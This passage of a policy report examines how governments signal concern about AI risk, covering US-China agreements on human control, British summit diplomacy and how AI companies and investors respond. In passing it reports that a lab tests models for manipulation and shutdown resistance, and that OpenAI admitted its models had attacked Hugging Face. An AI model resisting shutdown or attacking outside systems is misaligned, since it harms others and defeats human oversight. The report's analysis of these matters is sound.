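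The agreement is therefore not yet common knowledge. An American commander cannot assume that Chinese officers have orders to keep a human involved, and Chinese officers who read only their own government's account may not know that the US government thinks they have such orders. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

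### Two signals in the other direction

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. American policy had seemed to be moving the other way in May, when Reuters reported during the Beijing summit that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its best. Fudan University described chips as the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in their talks on AI. By that test, relations on AI got worse between May and November, even as the leaders announced more cooperation.

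Trump also rejected strong AI regulation on the day he met Xi. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. In September, Trump had agreed to the alert system but was similarly reluctant to add guardrails in case they weakened American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

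For Beijing, these signals are strong evidence that the United States would not limit its own AI for the sake of safety. The chip rules deserve more weight than the friendly interviews because they take sales away from American companies. But the signals are hardly any evidence of whether Washington wants to avoid an accidental war, since a government can try to win a technological race and still want a human to approve an attack. Bessent drew this distinction when he said that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

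The timing of the chip rules may have had little to do with Xi. They came during a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a businesswoman whom American security services reportedly suspected of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also mentions the Republican Party's losses in that month's elections. The administration was under pressure at home and had reason to look firm on China that week. Chinese officials could still fairly conclude that Washington was willing to let the rules overshadow the summit.

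### An ally tries to move the larger powers

Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting. Britain cannot slow the American and Chinese companies at the frontier by holding back its own, but it can bring governments together, as it did at Bletchley, and it has a testing institute whose findings others take seriously. As G20 president in 2027, it will host a meeting that American and Chinese leaders would normally attend.

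The Prime Minister's Office said that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The larger powers have already accepted human oversight in words, so all of them could sign a sentence on it without changing anything. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, and Bessent spoke on 10 November of keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

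The United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious incidents but have not promised to tell anyone else, so Britain might learn of an accident in a Chinese laboratory only if Washington passed on the warning. Wider disclosure would require more of both governments, and independent checks would be harder still for an American administration that keeps its own testing framework secret.

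The compact was only five days old on 5 December, so Washington's and Beijing's earlier statements are the best guide to how they will respond. Trump's opposition to strong regulation makes American support for binding checks unlikely. China has repeatedly asked for international rules but prefers to make them through the United Nations, and it would want to know whether British proposals allowed American chip controls. G20 leaders adopt declarations by consensus, so either government could weaken or block the text.

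Burnham will probably have to choose between a weak text that everyone signs and a stronger one that the most important governments refuse. The stronger one could still be useful if its signatories put it into practice, for example by requiring developers to report serious incidents in order to sell in their markets. Britain could make that proposal more convincing by passing such a law first. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has indicated he would rather agree international principles before introducing a dedicated AI bill. Waiting spares British companies a burden that their competitors do not bear, but it gives other governments little evidence that Britain would accept that burden.

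### Bodies, channels and laws

The most durable results of these summits are institutions. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the British one a week earlier, and it grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in funding, so the declaration did not create it. The summit probably gave officials a deadline and an audience. It led more directly to the *International AI Safety Report*, because governments commissioned the first edition there.

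The Seoul summit led to a network of national safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has run joint tests of AI models. At the Paris summit, officials and donors launched a foundation called Current AI, with $400 million in initial funding for AI that serves the public interest. The foundation went ahead even though the United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration.

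None of these declarations required anyone to pass a law, and it is hard to find a law that resulted from one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before Bletchley. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which Britain, the United States and the EU signed in September 2024, binds governments that ratify it, but negotiations had started in 2022. The American commitment at Bletchley did not outlast the Biden administration. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

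The channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 may be the most useful of these results if it works, because it could stop one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two governments had also promised another round of their dialogue by the end of November, but Xinhua's readouts from Shenzhen mention neither the dialogue nor the channel.

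The hotline between Washington and Moscow sets a demanding precedent for speed. The agreement of 20 June 1963 specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line was working 71 days later. By 5 December, the same amount of time had passed since the end of Xi's visit to Washington. Even if a line were working, one side might not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined.

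## How do companies respond to what governments say about AI risk?

Companies decide when to train, test and release a model, and a government's signal can affect those decisions in five ways. Executives may expect a new law, or expect courts and regulators to hold them liable under an existing one. They may want government contracts. Their investors may react to the signal. Executives may also expect the signal to change what competitors do, as when one laboratory's warning leads another to speed up.

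These routes can work against each other. A developer that heard Burnham's warning in November 2026 might test its next model more thoroughly because it expected a British law, or release the model early, before that law took effect.

### Managers who read about a law

The best evidence on the first two routes is an experiment on American managers, reported in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concern* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022). The team's earlier working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives most of the details.

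In August 2019, researchers surveyed 1,245 managers at healthcare, retail and transport businesses with at least 50 employees, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group read a general paragraph about bias, safety and privacy that mentioned no law, and each of the others read about one kind of regulation. The managers then estimated how many business processes they would use AI in the following year, on a scale from 0 to 10 or more. The average was 3.4.

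| What the managers read about | Effect on planned uses of AI |
|---|---|
| **A general AI law**, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act | Fell by about 16% |
| **Existing law** on negligence, employment and civil rights | Fell by more, though chance could explain the difference |
| **Their own industry's regulator** | Fell slightly, possibly by chance |
| **California's data privacy law** | Fell, but clearly so only after adjusting for differences between managers and between firms |

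All four texts led managers to attach more importance to safety, and none made them more concerned about layoffs. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the team's own summary, describes a trade-off between concern about ethics and willingness to adopt AI, which was sharper in small firms. The managers did not plan smaller AI budgets. Those who read about the general law would have spent 3 percentage points more of the budget on strategy, and managers generally offset this by spending less on training staff and buying software.

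The most surprising result is for existing laws. These already applied to the managers' firms, so the text only reminded managers of a risk they already faced. A government may therefore be able to change companies' plans without passing a new law. The text described the general law as taking effect in 2020, but Congress never passed it.

The weaker result for industry regulators is harder to interpret because managers in different industries read different messages. Healthcare managers read that their regulator would examine AI products before they went on sale, while transport managers read that theirs wanted to remove barriers to innovation. The average of their responses does not show that managers mind a specialist regulator less than a general law.

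The managers were also answering a seven-minute online survey, and people often don't carry out their plans. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation changed German tax advisers' beliefs and their plans to adopt AI, but had no detectable effect on the jobs they advertised over the following months.

Nearly all these people worked for firms that use AI, whereas the companies that most concern governments build it. A hospital can put off buying a chatbot with little harm, but a leading developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research, reports that expected regulation still matters inside companies because employees who want money for safety or ethics work cite existing and forthcoming laws to persuade their colleagues. They succeed most often where the company already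 has a strong compliance department. If a promised law helps these employees persuade others, a government's announcement that no law is coming should weaken their case.

### What investors notice

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT. OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service about four weeks later. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a study by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, who found that the shares of Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the ban. The investors in the study were reacting to the loss of a useful tool rather than to any danger from it.

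*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund study, found that when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, shares rose more for firms that already had a large presence in the EU and were hiring AI staff quickly. The study suggests that investors value experience with European rules. Companies with this experience may have less reason to resist new rules than competitors without it.

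In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to build daily measures of news about four kinds of AI risk, then tested whether shares that moved with each measure earned unusual returns. Only the measure labelled "misinformation" gave a consistent result. Buying the shares most sensitive to it and selling the least sensitive earned about half a percentage point a month more than standard models predict.

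The peaks in this measure mostly came from policy news, such as progress on the EU AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary commitments. In Shen's interpretation, such news makes future rules clearer, and investors want extra returns for holding shares that do badly when the rules are unclear. This is plausible, but Shen arrived at it after seeing which articles produced the peaks. The study also provides little evidence about loss of control, because Shen could not get a usable measure of failures in AI systems themselves from the articles. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded in the years studied, so any stock market pressure would have reached them only through large investors such as Microsoft and Google.

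### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following year. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

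Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies that made the commitments had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if its own publications showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

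The low scores on security partly result from the method. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public, and some of the 11 companies hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points and put much of the blame on the White House for writing vague commitments and not setting up a way to monitor them.

A high score is also weak evidence that the commitments worked. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that kind of testing. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, so they may have been the companies that would have done the most even without the commitments.

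*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that a company's statement of good intentions is informative only if such statements reliably accompany good behaviour. OpenAI and Apple both signed but followed up very differently, so their signatures told outsiders very little about either company.

Anthropic and OpenAI later accepted more specific arrangements, agreeing to give a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting or include every frontier company.

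### When officials wanted speed

Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, and Vance dismissed worries about safety in Paris three weeks later. Nobody withdrew the 2023 commitments, but TechCrunch reported in March that Anthropic had removed mention of them from its website. The company said it still stood by them.

Several companies then rewrote their own policies, and the reasons they gave help to show how much the new political climate mattered:

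| Company and date | Change | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| **Google**, February 2025 | Dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons | Global competition for leadership in AI, in which democracies should lead |
| **OpenAI**, April 2025 | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones | The conduct of competitors |
| **Google DeepMind**, September 2025 | Added manipulation and resistance to shutdown to the dangers it tests for | New research on those dangers |
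| **Anthropic**, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause whatever competitors did | Competitors, slow government action and the limits of its own tests |

The changes did not all go in one direction, and OpenAI attached conditions to its own, including a promise to announce if it relaxed a safeguard. Only Anthropic, in its explanation, referred directly to what the American government was failing to do.

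Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The third version, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the industry should do. According to TIME, the company would now consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were pushing ahead.

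In its announcement, Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly on safety and that policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also gave less political reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model was dangerous, and it thought it could not reach the highest levels of security without government help.

Anthropic's explanation is credible on one point, though a company that weakens a promise has an interest in blaming others. A law that applied to every developer would have protected Anthropic from competitors that cut corners, and by 2026 Washington had made clear that no such law was close. The political signal and the competitive pressure were therefore linked, because Anthropic learned from the signal that nobody would hold its competitors back.

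In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The threat of fines makes companies' promises more credible, which is what Fearon calls tying hands, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. This may have made flexible wording more attractive, though nobody has shown that it influenced Anthropic.

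Anthropic was much less flexible that month, even though it stood to lose government business. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

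Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract because other customers were paying it billions of dollars a year. The label was a more serious threat because it could drive those customers away too. The prospect of contracts probably influences companies more when they get much of their income from the government.

### A voluntary system and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber attacks. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically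 shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presented the order as a sharp change of course.

The order opened with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos. The models did not return until 1 July. According to GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*, the controls technically applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic also cut off Fable's public users inside the United States "to ensure compliance". The company went further than the controls required, presumably because it had no quick way to check which users were foreign.

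The two signals do not strictly contradict each other. The disclaimer covered only one section of one order, and export controls rest on separate legislation. A company lawyer who read the disclaimer closely would have seen that the government had kept all its other powers.

The withdrawal gave other developers more reason to think that refusing "voluntary" early access could lead to a forced withdrawal. Suppose that giving the government early access means a loss of 10 for a company, counting the delay and the risk to its secrets, and that a forced withdrawal would mean a loss of 100. If the company thinks that refusing access raises the chance of a withdrawal by 5 percentage points, refusing adds an expected loss of only 5, so it should refuse. If the Anthropic case persuades it that the increase is 20 points, the expected loss is 20, and it should volunteer access.

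Companies' cooperation with governments depends on their believing that it protects them. Anthropic had already agreed to give a federal agency early access, and the government still forced its models off the market. A competitor could conclude that cooperating is pointless, or even that showing officials a powerful model makes them more likely to restrict it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how the suspension affects companies' compliance.

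OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…*. Conner thinks the administration now has a licensing system in practice, regardless of the order's wording. The GPT-5.6 case is weaker evidence for this than Anthropic's, because OpenAI was already restricting some of its cyber security tools to trusted users and might have released the model gradually anyway.

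CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the secret framework was complete, but a company outside the talks could see what had happened to Anthropic and OpenAI more easily than it could learn the rules.

### Old law and new subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, approached AI risk through companies' legal liability. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

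The FTC needed no new AI law for its inquiry, because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The managers in the 2019 experiment reacted strongly to a reminder of existing law, and a subpoena is a much more forceful reminder. Anthropic said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Companies have reason to tell investors about every serious risk, so Anthropic's statement does not show that any design has changed.

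The inquiry could make companies more careful about safety or more guarded in what they publish. A false safety claim can count as deception, so the threat of legal action makes published promises more believable. But a company that expects investigators to study its incident reports may write fewer of them. OpenAI's admission in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face gave foreign governments some of their best evidence about loss of control. If officials punish such admissions, those governments may learn less about the next incident.

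The American record since 2023 suggests that companies respond to what a government says mainly because it helps them predict what the government will do. Companies made the 2023 commitments when many executives expected legislation, and they felt freer to revise their policies once legislation seemed less likely. They reacted within days or weeks to government actions such as the Italian ban and the American export controls. Comparing their responses to words and actions is not entirely fair, because a speech's gradual effect on a company's research priorities is harder to observe than the withdrawal of a product.

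### Chinese companies and official hints

The difference between government statements and government actions is smaller in China. Officials there have wide discretion over licences, subsidies and investigations, so a company may treat a regulator's private suggestion as an order.

In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CNBC that China would not get America's best, second-best or even third-best technology, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American products. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The newspaper also reported that in September China's internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering another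 Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

Lutnick's boast that Washington wanted China to depend on American chips may have cost Nvidia sales that the US government had just approved, because it gave Chinese officials who opposed the purchases an argument against them. It was probably not the main cause, since Beijing had wanted to replace foreign chips for years and had also questioned the H20's security, which Nvidia defended.

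Chinese companies cannot always do what officials want. After the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, the authorities encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them, met persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

Encouragement from national leaders can affect companies as much as restriction. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies, including Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, whose businesses regulators had spent years restricting. A week later Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. It must have been planning that investment already, but the meeting may have made its executives feel safe announcing such ambitious plans.

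In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments under a government-backed industry alliance. The commitments resembled the American ones and included promises to test models and protect data. Chinese companies have stronger reasons to follow the binding rules on political content, because a chatbot that breaks those rules can lose its permission to operate.

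*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tries to measure how Chinese developers respond to signals from Washington. It examines how often programmers copied software projects on the website GitHub around four American measures, from the CHIPS Act of August 2022 to the export rules of December 2024. It uses the time of day to separate Chinese activity from American, which is a rough guide at best. A bigger problem is that ChatGPT appeared within eight weeks after the October 2022 chip controls, and DeepSeek released its V3 model within four weeks after the December 2024 rules. A burst of activity after either date could easily be a response to the new model.

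### Companies that shape the signal

Companies also influence what governments say about AI, and American companies have often done so by warning about competition from China. Transformer traces this to 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build AI with general abilities like a person's, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned that strict rules could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

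Companies seeking government contracts have invoked the rivalry with China, as have companies seeking fewer rules. The heads of Palantir and Scale AI both urged the United States to win the contest in military AI. Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to support requests ranging from data centres to copyright.

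It is harder to show that the lobbying changed policy. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". They also set up a website with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. A year later he signed the law that made companies publish safety frameworks.

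People in the industry reply that the race with China is real. David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, pointed to DeepSeek's R1 as proof that China was a serious competitor, and Chinese models have improved a great deal since. Companies disagree about how the United States should respond. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States militarily, and he wants tighter controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and argues that the United States wins by sharing its technology with the world.

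Each company's position fits its commercial interests, which is a reason to check its claims about China against other evidence. The claims may still be true, and some executives probably believe them. Critics of the race story also have connections. Transformer, for example, discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and paid for research at institutions that shaped Biden's policy on chips.

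Evidence of company influence is more direct for the executive order of June 2026. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several prominent technology executives had objected, and that the version he signed was narrower. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to concern that the order could harm American competitiveness. A foreign government that read the final text as Washington's own view of AI risk would have overlooked the companies' influence on it.

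Such language also reaches people abroad the companies were not addressing. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan was released. She heard a Chinese participant complain that its opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.
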